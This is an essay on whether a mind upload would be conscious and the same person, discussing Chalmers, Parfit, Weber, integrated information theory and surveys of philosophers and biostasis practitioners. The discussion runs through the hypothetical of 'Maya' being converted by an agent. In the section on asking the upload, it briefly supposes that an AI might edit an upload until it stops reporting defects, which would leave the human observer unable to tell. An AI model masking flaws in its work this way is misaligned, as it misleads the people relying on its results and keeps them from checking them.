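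The philosopher Wang Huaping argues in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026) that consciousness is a form of mortal computation, which depends on one particular physical system and ends when that system does. Such computation needs a constant flow of energy, has settings tuned to the quirks of the hardware it developed on, and wears out irreversibly. Wang finds all three features in conscious brains. Under deep anaesthesia, for instance, the brain's energy use falls markedly. He grants that functionally equivalent chips are logically possible, but denies that the laws of nature allow them, because a neuron works only with the right chemistry, blood supply and supporting cells around it. He also makes a claim about identity, that if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to "it" and not to "me".

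The parallels are weaker evidence than Wang suggests. A functionalist also expects an anaesthetised brain to use less energy, since it is doing less. Settings tuned to one brain's quirks would be useless in another brain, but an emulation could copy the quirks along with the settings. Everything known to have been conscious wears out, but that doesn't mean consciousness requires wearing out. Wang's engineering point is more troubling for someone facing conversion. If chips could match a neuron's signals for a week but not its slow adjustments over years, Maya's upload might start out as a functional duplicate and gradually stop being one.

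*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* raises a further difficulty for the view that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Behaviourally sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many different substrates, and it would be odd to deny that they feel anything merely because of their chemistry. However, the post doesn't rule out that carbon can support consciousness but silicon can't.

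### The program or the machine

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious, one unrelated to whether it is alive. The theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect its own states as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately, and measures this power as Φ. Physical feedback loops can raise Φ, while a system whose signals pass in only one direction has a Φ of zero.

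In a conventional computer, a processor fetches the state of a simulated neuron from memory, updates it, writes it back and moves on to the next. The simulated neurons influence one another according to the program, but the transistors aren't connected in anything like that pattern. Standard computers therefore lack the causal structure the theory requires, whatever they are running. For this reason, as Bekkers and Ciaunica note, people generally regard the theory as incompatible with functionalism.

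On this theory, chips that replaced the neurons in place, with the same physical connections, might preserve consciousness, but it would be reduced or lost once the processing moved by radio to an ordinary computer outside the skull. The person's behaviour wouldn't change, so the theory's defenders have to accept something Chalmers calls implausible, that a mind's experience could shrink or vanish while its judgments stay the same. Chalmers had tried to rule this out by imagining tiny people who do the neurons' jobs, then double up on the work and keep written records, until one person does everything. If experience can't fade during that process either, a single processor working through a list should be enough for consciousness. But the theory's defenders would reject this step for the same reason they deny that consciousness would survive the move by radio.

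Functionalists can respond with the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Integrated information theory implies that only the network with loops can be conscious, yet any experiment that relies on the two systems' reports will give the same result for both. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends this problem to functionalism. Suppose a program is replaced with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a functionalist theory implies that this replacement changes whether the system is conscious, the theory conflicts with the reports, which haven't changed. If the theory could never imply such a change, it merely tracks the reports and is trivial. The unfolding argument therefore doesn't leave functionalism in a better position than integrated information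 theory.

If Tononi's theory is right, Maya's survival could depend on the design of the hardware. Computronium built to run any program as efficiently as possible might not make her upload conscious. An agent could instead wire the computronium so that its physical connections mirror those of her brain, but if the agent checked only how her upload behaved, it would see no reason to use the extra resources.

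### What 67 experts thought

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They asked how likely it was that digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, were possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, and the most common was 100%. The median was 88% for brain simulations and 70% for machine-learning systems.

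These figures are high, but Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also mention a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind in which functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view, with only about 36% support. The two results are compatible, since one can reject functionalism and still think digital minds are possible. Some respondents gave the gradual-replacement argument as a reason, so their confidence rests partly on that argument and shouldn't count as separate evidence for its conclusion.

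The survey question was also much easier to say yes to than Maya's, because Caviola and Saad asked whether *some* brain simulations could in principle have experiences. If we take the 88% at face value and assume a 60% chance that, given that some could, Maya's emulation on this hardware is one of them, the chance that her upload is conscious is 0.88 × 0.6, or about 53%. The survey provides no evidence about the 60%, which depends on how detailed the scan is and which theory of consciousness is true.

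### Asking the upload

Asking Maya's upload whether she is conscious would not settle the question. Chalmers says there is no point in performing the experiment with the backup circuit, because we already know he would report that nothing had changed. The same reasoning applies to a complete upload. Maya would have said she was conscious, and the upload says so too because the emulation reproduces the process that would have made her say it.

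In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)},$$

where *C* is the upload's being conscious and *R* is its report that it is. For a faithful emulation, *R* is practically certain either way, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the odds stay where they were. Someone who was 53% confident before the conversation should be 53% confident after it. Tears, jokes and a moving account of the sunset don't help, since a faithful emulation would produce those either way as well.

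People would probably still believe that uploads are conscious. Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives behave normally after having part of their brains replaced, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. This prediction concerns only what people will believe, so it would come true even if Searle was right.

A functionalist may object that this makes an upload's claim to be conscious sound more mysterious than it is. People presumably say they are conscious because they are. If the same causal process leads an upload to say so, it would be strange for that process to include consciousness in people but not in the upload. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on evidence that the process is the same, which comes from inspecting the scan and the hardware. The upload's words alone can't provide that evidence, since a recording of Maya could contain the same words.

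The upload's testimony is more useful when it is unexpected. If she said that colours looked grey, or that she felt nothing at all, that would be a sign that the emulation differed from the original. A careful agent would then check its work, but a less careful one could edit her until she stopped saying it. When B watched his upload appear to enjoy itself on the screen, he could not tell whether the AI had edited it in this way. Even if the picture was accurate, he could not have told from it whether anyone was enjoying anything.

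## Would the upload be the same person?

Suppose an upload of Maya is conscious, remembers learning to swim when she was nine, and says that she is Maya. She might still be wrong, since somebody can be exactly like Maya without being her.

The word "identical" covers two relations. Two new copies of a newspaper are qualitatively identical, because they are exactly alike, but they aren't numerically identical, because there are two of them. Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule and so has the same conscious states. If somebody killed Chalmers, he would still die, and the twin's survival would be at most a consolation. He concludes that a system with the same functional organization as a person needn't be that person, although he thinks it would have the same conscious states. His replacement argument for conscious uploads therefore can't show that an upload would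 be Maya.

### Theories of survival

Most philosophers think survival requires some kind of continuity over time, but they disagree about which kind. Hardly anyone thinks it requires keeping the same matter, because brains replace their matter over the years.

Biological theorists hold that a person survives only if their brain, or the whole living organism, survives. Psychological theorists require psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The chains answer an objection that Thomas Reid raised in 1785 against theories based on memory. Suppose Maya at 40 remembers being eight, and at 80 she remembers being 40 but not being eight. If direct memory determined who was the same person, Maya at 80 would be the same person as Maya at 40, who would be the same person as Maya at eight, but Maya at 80 would not be the same person as Maya at eight, which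 is a contradiction. A chain of overlapping memories avoids this by linking all three.

Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough.

| | Destructive uploading | Nondestructive uploading | Gradual uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological theory | Maya dies | Maya survives as the original, and the upload is someone else | Maya may survive while the rest of her body lives |
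| Psychological theory | Maya survives as the upload | Both successors qualify, so the theory needs a rule for branching | Maya survives |
| Closest-continuer theory | Maya survives as the upload | Maya survives as the original | Maya survives, since the partly replaced brain is always her closest successor |

The biological row has "may" because biological theorists disagree about what Maya needs to survive. If she needs an intact biological brain, gradual uploading kills her at some point. If she only needs to remain a living organism, she could survive with an artificial brain much as she could with an artificial hip. In conversion, she would not survive on this second view either once the agent takes the rest of her body for hardware.

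The closest-continuer theory has an odd consequence if the agent scans Maya on Monday and takes her body apart on Friday. Until Friday, the original is Maya, because she is the closer of the two successors. After that, only the upload is left, so she may become Maya on Friday without anything happening to her. A defender could say that the upload isn't close enough because she has no memory of the original's last four days, but people can lose four days of memory to a bad concussion, and nobody thinks they have died.

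Some philosophers doubt that any theory will help. In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) finds problems with the views that an uploaded person would be a soul, a computer or part of one, a pattern, or a simulated object. He adds that whatever people are now, copying their mental states to a computer doesn't seem to move them into it.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers sets out an argument for each side. The pessimistic one starts from nondestructive uploading. Yesterday a man called Dave had his brain uploaded without damage, so there are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the old brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on the computer. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is some sort of copy. It also seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that he keeps them because he *is* Dave. The argument then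 goes:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second line is plausible because destroying a brain in one room doesn't seem like a way to turn somebody in another room into Dave.

An optimist has to reject one of the first two lines. Closest-continuer theorists reject the second, saying that DigiDave is Dave only when he has no closer rival, which makes his identity depend on something outside him. An optimist could instead reject the first and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave is still around. But BioDave has at least as good a claim, so both would be Dave, and BioDave would be DigiDave. This is hard to believe, since BioDave could have a cold while DigiDave does not.

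Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, in which one person splits into two. In the standard example, surgeons put the left and right halves of a brain into separate bodies, and both keep functioning well. Following Parfit, the optimist can say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being numerically identical to either, and that survival is what matters. This reply accepts the first line as a claim about identity but rejects it as a claim about survival, which was Dave's worry. But if Dave survives equally as both, it isn't clear why BioDave should keep the house.

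### Replacing Dave one per cent at a time

The optimistic argument starts from gradual uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months none of the original is left. One premise is that he is conscious throughout.

1. After each month's replacement, the patient is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If so, the patient after 100 months is Dave.
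3. Therefore, the patient after 100 months is Dave.

The second line uses only the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. A pessimist who rejects the first line has to say that one of the operations ends Dave's life. Chalmers then makes the operations smaller, until each replaces a single neuron. If replacing one neuron can kill Dave, then perhaps the ordinary death of a neuron can kill anyone without their noticing. If the pessimist instead says that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies little by little, then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be killing everybody little by little too.

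Chalmers also argues more directly that Dave survives. Replacing one neuron, or a small group, doesn't interrupt Dave's consciousness. If nothing interrupts it, he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end, which Chalmers regards as an extremely strong basis for saying that the person continues.

This covers an agent willing to spend eight years on each person. To cover one in a hurry, Chalmers needs another argument:

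1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
3. Therefore, Dave survives instant uploading.

Chalmers argues for the second line by imagining the procedure sped up. If Dave survives when it takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive when it takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. Chalmers admits that the argument from a continuous stream of consciousness gets weaker once each step replaces a large part of the brain, but he can't find a difference in principle between slow and fast replacement.

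Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to reject this step from gradual to instant uploading. Perhaps the partly replaced brains in between are needed to carry Dave's identity from the old brain to the new one. Similarly, people tend to say that the ship of Theseus is still the same ship if carpenters replace its planks over several years, but that a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because the question about the ship, unlike the one about Dave, seems partly verbal.

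The arguments from nondestructive and from gradual uploading lead to opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so they can't both be sound. Chalmers is instinctively optimistic, but unsure enough that he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would happily undergo it rather than stay in an increasingly slow biological body.

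### Can speed make the difference?

Many people go further than Chalmers and hold that gradual uploading preserves a person while scanning and copying kills them. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does.

They remove every difference they can between scan-and-copy and gradual replacement. In their version of scan-and-copy, technicians scan the brain by serial sectioning, then build a new one out of artificial neurons that is identical, down to the last atom, to the brain gradual replacement would have produced. They also assume that everything works perfectly, because their opponents say that the upload would be "just a copy" even then. To connect the two procedures, they use a third, called instant replacement. The artificial neurons learn their functions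 inside the brain, as in gradual replacement, but a master switch makes them all take over at once.

Scan-and-copy and instant replacement then differ mainly in distance. Even inside the skull, an artificial neuron can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces, so the neuron's function moves some 10 to 100 microns. Anyone who thinks moving it microns is safe but moving it metres is fatal must accept either a sharp cut-off, where one more micron turns survival into death, or a blend, where a brain built at some middling distance is, say, 30% Maya and 70% a new person. Wiley and Koene can't make sense of creating 70% of a person. They also suspect that microns seem safe only because humans don't notice them, and ask whether much smaller aliens would draw the line in the same place.

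Wiley and Koene support this with a sum that doesn't work. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, a figure that *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends against the older estimate of 100 billion. If each neuron's work moves 10 to 100 microns, the moves add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres, and Wiley and Koene ask what difference a few metres across a room could make after that. But they add up the moves in only one procedure. If the work of 86 billion neurons moves three metres across a room, the total is 258 million kilometres. Each neuron's work still moves microns in one procedure and metres in the other. The main point holds without the sum, because nobody has explained why either distance should affect who someone is.

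Instant and gradual replacement differ in speed, and "gradual" is faster than it sounds. At 1,000 neurons a second, working day and night,

$$\frac{86{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ neurons}}{1{,}000 \text{ neurons per second}} = 86{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 995 \text{ days}.$$

Replacing all of a patient's neurons in 100 days would require about 10,000 replacements a second, and doing it in one day would require a million. Wiley and Koene apply their dilemma again to these speeds. If Maya survives at 1,000 neurons a second but dies when the switch replaces them all at once, then either some exact rate is the first fatal one, or there is a range of rates at which the result is only partly Maya. The finished brains are the same in every case, so no measurement of them could reveal which rates were fatal. Wiley and Koene use Occam's razor to conclude that speed has no connection to identity.

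This may look like the puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees at the start that a large mound and a single grain differ, whereas the dispute about uploading is over whether the two ends of the series differ. This is a fair reply to someone who simply assumes that scan-and-copy is death, but it doesn't show that the ends are alike.

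The appeal to identical brains would also imply that Chalmers's twin, whose brain is exactly like his, is the same person as Chalmers, which he is not. If a perfect duplicate of Maya formed by chance on a distant planet, with no causal connection to her, hardly anyone would think that she had survived there. Whether someone is Maya therefore depends partly on how they came to exist, and measuring the finished brain would not reveal that either. The argument still poses a good challenge, which is to explain what changes about that history when a procedure takes an instant instead of 1,000 days.

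### A thing that causes itself to continue

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, tries to meet the challenge. He defends the combination that Wiley and Koene call a fallacy, but agrees with them that speed in itself is irrelevant. He thinks the important thing is immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A ball is red and round today largely because it was red and round yesterday. If somebody kicks the ball, the causation is not immanent, because one thing is acting on another.

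Weber thinks ordinary objects need a good deal of immanent causation to persist. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled over the centuries and someone arranged all the original matter exactly as before, the result, according to Weber, would be a replica. Similarly, if a garage replaces every part of a car over 20 years, the owner still has the same car, but if the mechanics throw all the parts away and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car.

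Gradual replacement preserves immanent causation because an object incorporates each new part once the part has worked in it for a while. The part then counts as old and can help carry the object forward. Weber gives a toy model of an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become old. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment and 97 are old, so the level of immanent causation is 97%. The level is 85% if five parts are replaced per unit of time, 70% if ten are, and zero if all 100 are replaced at once.

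The model can be put more generally. Let *T* be the time the whole replacement takes at a steady rate, and *τ* the time a new part takes to become an old one. As long as *τ* is no longer than *T*, the proportion of new parts never rises above *τ*/*T*, so the lowest level of immanent causation during the process is

$$I = 1 - \frac{\tau}{T}.$$

The number of parts cancels out, so the formula works as well for 86 billion neurons as for 100 parts. If an artificial neuron takes a day to become an old part, the share of old parts never falls below 99.9% in a 1,000-day upload but falls to zero in a 24-hour upload. So the slow and fast procedures do differ in their histories.

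Weber applies this to people using what he calls the narrow mental view, which he thinks is arguably the standard view of personal identity. On this view, a person's later mental states must come from their earlier ones through the same continuing mental hardware, normally the brain in humans. In gradual uploading, one piece of hardware slowly turns from cells into silicon. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy each involve two pieces, and the person dies with the first.

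### How slow is slow enough?

Weber assumes only that *τ* is more than zero, but the result depends heavily on its size. If an artificial neuron becomes an old part after a hundredth of a second, perhaps because it has passed on one or two signals, then replacing the whole brain in one minute keeps the level above 99.98%. If this takes a year, even the 1,000-day procedure lowers the level to about 64%. Weber gives no way to measure *τ*, so Maya can't use his theory to decide whether she needs a three-year procedure or whether an afternoon is enough.

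Another problem is Weber's claim that in instant replacement, the earlier states of the biological brain don't cause the first state of the silicon brain. In Wiley and Koene's version, each artificial neuron has been learning from its biological neighbour, so the silicon brain starts in the state it does because of the brain it replaces. Weber's best answer is that this is one thing acting on another, as when a pianist's playing produces a recording. That is reasonable, but it will persuade only people who already think that a person needs the same continuing hardware. On the wide mental view, any causal connection between earlier and later mental states is enough, including learning by imitation.

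Weber admits that his view doesn't escape the dilemma about cut-offs and blends. If a low enough level of immanent causation is fatal, there must be either an exact level at which it becomes fatal or borderline cases of survival. But the same dilemma arises for trees and cars, and most people still think that a car can survive gradual but not sudden replacement of its parts. According to Weber, partial survival is harder to accept for people than for trees or cars because people imagine their own survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience. He thinks this is a fact about imagination that leaves open whether there are borderline cases of survival.

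This is enough to rebut the charge of fallacy. Someone can consistently choose gradual uploading and refuse scan-and-copy, as Weber says he would. He neither shows nor claims to show that this choice would be right.

If Weber is right, gradual uploading gets Maya safely into one set of artificial neurons but doesn't protect her after that. An agent that runs billions of uploads will probably want to move them between machines, restore them from backups after a fault, or transfer them to better computronium. Each of these means reading the state of one piece of hardware and recreating it in another, which is scan-and-copy again. On the narrow view, Maya could survive three years of careful surgery and then die the first time the agent copied her to other hardware. To avoid this, she would need the agent to replace her hardware piece by piece for as long as she lived.

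### The multiplicity objection

Data is easy to copy, so an agent that can run one upload of Maya can run two. Pessimists argue that if Maya could survive uploading, there could be several digital versions of her, but one person can't literally become many. They conclude that she doesn't survive even when the agent makes only one upload. Weber (2025) sets out and then answers this objection in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism*.

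The logic of identity gives the objection its force. If Maya is upload A and Maya is also upload B, then

$$\text{Maya} = A, \quad \text{Maya} = B \quad \Rightarrow \quad A = B.$$

But the agent could delete A tonight and leave B running, and a single person can't be both deleted and running. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, compares this with identical twins, which form when an early embryo splits in two, as about one in 200 do. The twins aren't numerically identical to each other, so they can't both be numerically identical to the original embryo. The blog answers "Maybe. Yes, and also no" to the question of whether the embryo survives.

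One of Weber's two replies is that pessimists can't establish that optimism has the troublesome implication. An optimist might hold, for example, that psychological continuity counts as identity only when it doesn't branch. A single upload would then be Maya, but if there were two, neither would be. This rule is consistent, but it implies that the agent could end Maya's existence by pressing the button a second time, without touching the upload already running.

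His other reply is that a person could plausibly become several distinct people without being numerically identical to each of them. Wiley and Koene also favour a branching view, on which one mind splits into descendants with equal claims to be its continuation. The philosopher David Lewis preserved the logic of identity differently. He held that in such cases there were two people all along, who shared a body and every thought until the split, so nobody becomes two people.

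The objection's weakest step is from what could have happened to what did happen. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing half of the patient's brain, and, as Wiley and Koene point out, doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived. If surgeons had kept the other half alive in a second body, and it too had woken up with the patient's memories, there would have been two candidates for being the patient. Nobody would conclude from that possibility that the actual patient, who has no rival, died on the operating table. If a possible rival doesn't matter there, pessimists need to explain why it matters for a single upload.

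The objection that the mere possibility of a duplicate rules out survival also applies to gradual uploading, the kind cautious people prefer. Wiley and Koene note that this in-place replacement could also be nondestructive, leaving the biological brain unharmed beside an artificial duplicate.

Their own positive account, however, has trouble with duplicates. They compare a person to a book, which remains one work however many copies are printed, so Maya would be the information and her brain merely one copy of it. They apply this only to destructive uploading, where the brain and the upload never exist at the same time. If two uploads ran side by side, the comparison would fail fairly quickly, because the uploads would go on to live different lives, while copies of a book keep the same text.

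### What philosophers and practitioners think

Two surveys asked about cases like these. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). About 1,000 answered. Nearly 1,600 answered a similar question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. The percentages in the table include people who only leaned towards an answer.

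| Who answered, and about what | Survival | Death | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers in 2009, teletransporter | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Philosophers in 2020, teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Philosophers in 2020, uploading | 27% | 54% | 18% |
| Biostasis practitioners in 2025, emulation | 73% | 23% | 5% |

Twice as many philosophers said uploading is death as said it is survival, even though the psychological theory of identity was the most popular in the same survey, with 44% support against 19% for the biological theory. Psychological theorists do tend to expect survival. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of them called teletransportation survival and 22% called it death, while 12% of biological theorists called it survival and 70% called it death. A further 12% of philosophers held that identity is an extra fact beyond biology and psychology, and they favored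 death over survival by 47% to 33%.

This may be partly because the survey didn't ask respondents to assume that the emulation was conscious. Someone who leaves a teletransporter has an ordinary biological brain, so respondents had little reason to doubt that this person would be conscious. Doubts about consciousness could explain some of the 14-percentage-point higher share choosing death for uploading. The comparison is rough, because only a random sixth of the respondents and those who chose to answer extra questions were asked about uploading. In any case, the 54% figure is a poor guide to the chance that a *conscious* upload would fail to be Maya. The question also didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual or sudden, so philosophers who agree with Weber could reasonably have given either answer.

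(The teletransporter figures don't show that philosophers became more pessimistic after 2009. The 2020 survey covered many more departments and counted skipped questions differently.)

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who work on biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them. Of the 46 practitioners invited, 22 responded. The survey asked what they thought of whole brain emulation as a way to revive them personally, supposing it was done optimally, perhaps on computers built to resemble the brain. It asked anyone who would never want biostasis to answer for someone they knew who had signed up for it.

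Thirteen people mostly or fully expected that emulation "would be revival and allow for continuity of experience", and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival.

McKenzie and colleagues had only 22 respondents, so each accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. They recruited some of them at a conference, where two or three different guests could have changed the result noticeably. They also warn that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic about their own field than other people are, and cite another survey in which only about half of people interested in having themselves frozen thought that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. The two groups may also disagree less about identity than it appears from the table, because McKenzie and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an ideal emulation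 and the PhilPapers question did not.

As with consciousness, asking the uploads wouldn't settle whether they were the same people. One practitioner commented that a faithful emulation of someone keen on emulation would still be keen on it, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was running on a computer.

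## Does it matter whether the upload is the same person?

Even if uploading is death, as most of the philosophers surveyed thought, Maya might lose very little by being converted. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that when people want to survive, what they should want is for someone in the future to be psychologically connected to them in the right ways. This can happen even if that person is not them.

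### One brain in two bodies

Parfit's argument starts close to ordinary medicine and changes one thing at a time.

1. A man's body is failing, so surgeons move his whole brain into the healthy body of his identical twin, whose own brain has stopped working. The man survives, much as a patient survives a heart transplant.
2. People have survived strokes and injuries that put half of the brain out of action. The man could therefore survive with half a brain.
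3. So he would also survive if the surgeons moved only half of his brain and destroyed the rest.
4. Now suppose he is one of triplets, and the surgeons put the other half into his second brother's body instead of destroying it. Two people wake up. Each has his character, remembers his life and believes he is the man who went into the operation.

After the two transplants, the man survives as neither of the resulting people, as only one of them, or as both. It is odd to say he survives as neither, since each transplant would have saved him if the other had failed. As Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If he survives as only one, there is no reason to pick one over the other. If he is both, then two men could meet years later, fail to recognise each other and play tennis, and they would be a single person playing against himself.

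Parfit thinks that once we know what happened in the operation, there is nothing left to find out about whether either survivor is the original man. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone could know exactly what had happened without deciding whether the old party still existed. If we have to describe the operation in terms of identity, he says, the best description is that neither survivor is the original man. But if one transplant had failed, everyone would have said that the man had survived, and his relation to each survivor contains everything it would have contained in that case. Identity therefore can't be what he has reason to care about.

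Someone who believes in indivisible souls can reject this, because the soul might go to only one of the bodies, even if nobody could tell which. Parfit replies that we have no evidence of such souls. He adds that when surgeons disconnected the two halves of patients' brains, they produced two separate streams of consciousness, both continuous with the earlier one.

### Relation R

Parfit's name for what matters is Relation R, which has two ingredients. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief. It comes in degrees, and it is strong when there are at least half as many links from one day to the next as in most actual lives. *Psychological continuity*, the overlapping chain that joins Maya at 80 to herself at eight, needs strong connectedness at every step. On this account,

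$$\text{being the same person} = \text{Relation R} + \text{no rival successor}.$$

The second term causes the problem in the case of the triplets, and it seems too trivial to determine whether someone lives or dies.

In ordinary life, these links hold because the same brain continues to exist. Parfit says any cause will do, including a scan and a radio signal. Uploading depends on this claim, and the surgical case doesn't establish it, because each survivor has half of the original brain. Someone could accept everything about the triplets and still hold that what matters is keeping enough of one's brain, and so fear uploading but not division.

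### The branch line

In Parfit's second case, no brain tissue passes from the original person to the replica. A man has often travelled to Mars by teletransporter, which destroys his body and builds a replica there. One day he presses the button and stays where he is, because a new scanner records people without destroying them. He then learns that the scanner seems to have damaged his heart and that he must expect to die within a few days. His replica on Mars is healthy and can expect to live another 40 years. Over the intercom, the replica promises to look after the man's wife and children and to finish his book.

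Most people would think the man's prospects nearly as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit claims that the man should regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admits that he would find this hard to believe if he were in the man's position. He adds that, equally, ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. People think death will deprive them of a specially intimate relation to a future person, but Parfit holds that nobody has that relation, even to the person who will wake up in their bed tomorrow.

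### What this does to Maya's total

In the earlier example, Maya would have had 40 more years worth 200 units, and her upload gets 300 years worth 600. If the upload was somebody else, Maya had simply lost 200. On Parfit's view, the upload's 600 units count for her anyway, because Relation R holds. Suppose that accepting his view also makes her care less about the future in general, by some factor *k*. This reduces both sides equally:

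$$k \times 600 - k \times 200 = k \times 400.$$

She has less at stake than she thought, but conversion still comes out ahead.

That assumes her links to the upload stay equally strong for 300 years, which they may not. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, discuss what happens if a future year counts in proportion to how strongly a person is connected to it, and the connection weakens at each step. If each year is worth *u* and a share *w* of a person's psychology carries over from one year to the next, *n* years are worth

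$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u\,w^{i}.$$

Applied to Maya, with the same rate of fading in both lives, the results are:

| Psychology carried over each year | 40 ordinary years at 5 | 300 simulated years at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 600 |
| 99% | 164 | 188 |
| 98% | 136 | 98 |

If a person's connection to her upload fades by 1% a year, nearly all of the gain from conversion disappears. At 2%, conversion harms her, because most of the benefit goes to someone who is barely connected to her. Preserving her memories could slow the fading, but Gustafsson and Kosonen suspect that long-lived uploads would discard old memories to make room for more useful information. Each year's upload wants next year's upload to remember her, but has less reason to care whether it remembers her predecessors.

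The fading of the connection matters only if its strength matters. If an unbroken chain is enough, every year counts in full. Gustafsson and Kosonen remark that Parfit wavered between these two views.

### The original left behind

If the agent scans Maya without harming her, a woman is still sitting in the scanner. The upload may be having a wonderful time, but she will never feel it. Does she have any reason to be pleased, beyond knowing that someone very like her is happy?

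Parfit would say that she has nearly as much reason as if the life were her own. But Gustafsson and Kosonen think it plausible that the relation that matters runs only forwards in time, which gives a different answer. The upload grew out of Maya as she was at the moment of the scan, and nothing the original has thought since then has affected it. Before the scan, Maya has this relation to both successors, but afterwards each successor has it only to her own future, just as two sisters descend from the same mother but not from each other.

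There is another reason to make Relation R run only forwards in time. *Fission, sameness, and survival* objects that the relation also holds across branches, so each successor would count as surviving in the other. The paper argues that this leaves Parfit with a circular notion of identity, a relation that fails to capture what people mean by survival, or meaningless talk of "branching". Adding a direction removes the link across branches, but it also means giving up Parfit's verdict on the man with the damaged heart, who has already left the scanner when he hears about his replica.

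The forward-only relation also makes sense of a thought experiment in *Killed by bad philosophy*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010). A researcher plans to copy a volunteer called John and then stick a pin into one of the two Johns. Beforehand, John says it doesn't matter which. After the copying, the researcher announces that he will prick John A. John A is afraid, and John B is visibly relieved. Hayworth's researcher concludes that people are illogical about the self, since the two Johns differ only in trivial ways. But if the relation runs forwards, John was right not to mind which one was pricked and John A is right to be afraid, because John had two futures before the copying and John A has only one.

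For conversion, this reverses the usual view of which scan is gentler. If the agent destroys Maya's brain during the scan on Monday, she goes directly from one future to another. If it scans her painlessly and takes her apart on Friday, the woman it takes apart loses 40 years of life and doesn't get the upload's life in return. So B, in the forum dialogue, was right not to be reassured by watching his upload enjoy itself.

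Maya does get something from the upload. Parfit distinguishes direct concern, such as dread of pain and death, from derivative concern, which people have for their own future because they want to finish things and protect those they love. The upload can finish her novel and visit her brother, which satisfies most of her derivative concern but does not relieve her dread.

A defender of Parfit might say that four days is too short to matter. A patient who takes a sedative and will forget the next ten minutes doesn't regard them as the last ten minutes of her life. Perhaps the original should likewise think of herself as about to lose four days, not 40 years. Unlike the original's, however, the patient's later mental states are still caused by her sedated ones, through the same brain. It is hard to say whether this difference matters if, as Parfit holds, psychological continuity matters whatever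 its cause. In any case, the reply gets weaker as more time passes after the scan. An original whom the agent left alone for 20 years could hardly be consoled by a scan from before her children were born.

### A dilemma for people who want to be uploaded

Transhumanists hope to use technology to escape human limits, including death, and many look forward to uploading. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, accuses them of a "philosophical bait-and-switch". They promote uploading by promising that *you* will avoid death and enjoy a marvellous future, but they explain how you could survive the procedure by saying that a person is only a pattern of psychological connections. According to Weir, Parfit showed that these claims conflict. If a person is only such a pattern, it doesn't much matter whether the person in the marvellous future is you. It could matter enormously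 only if being you were some deep further fact, and nobody knows whether a scanner would preserve that fact.

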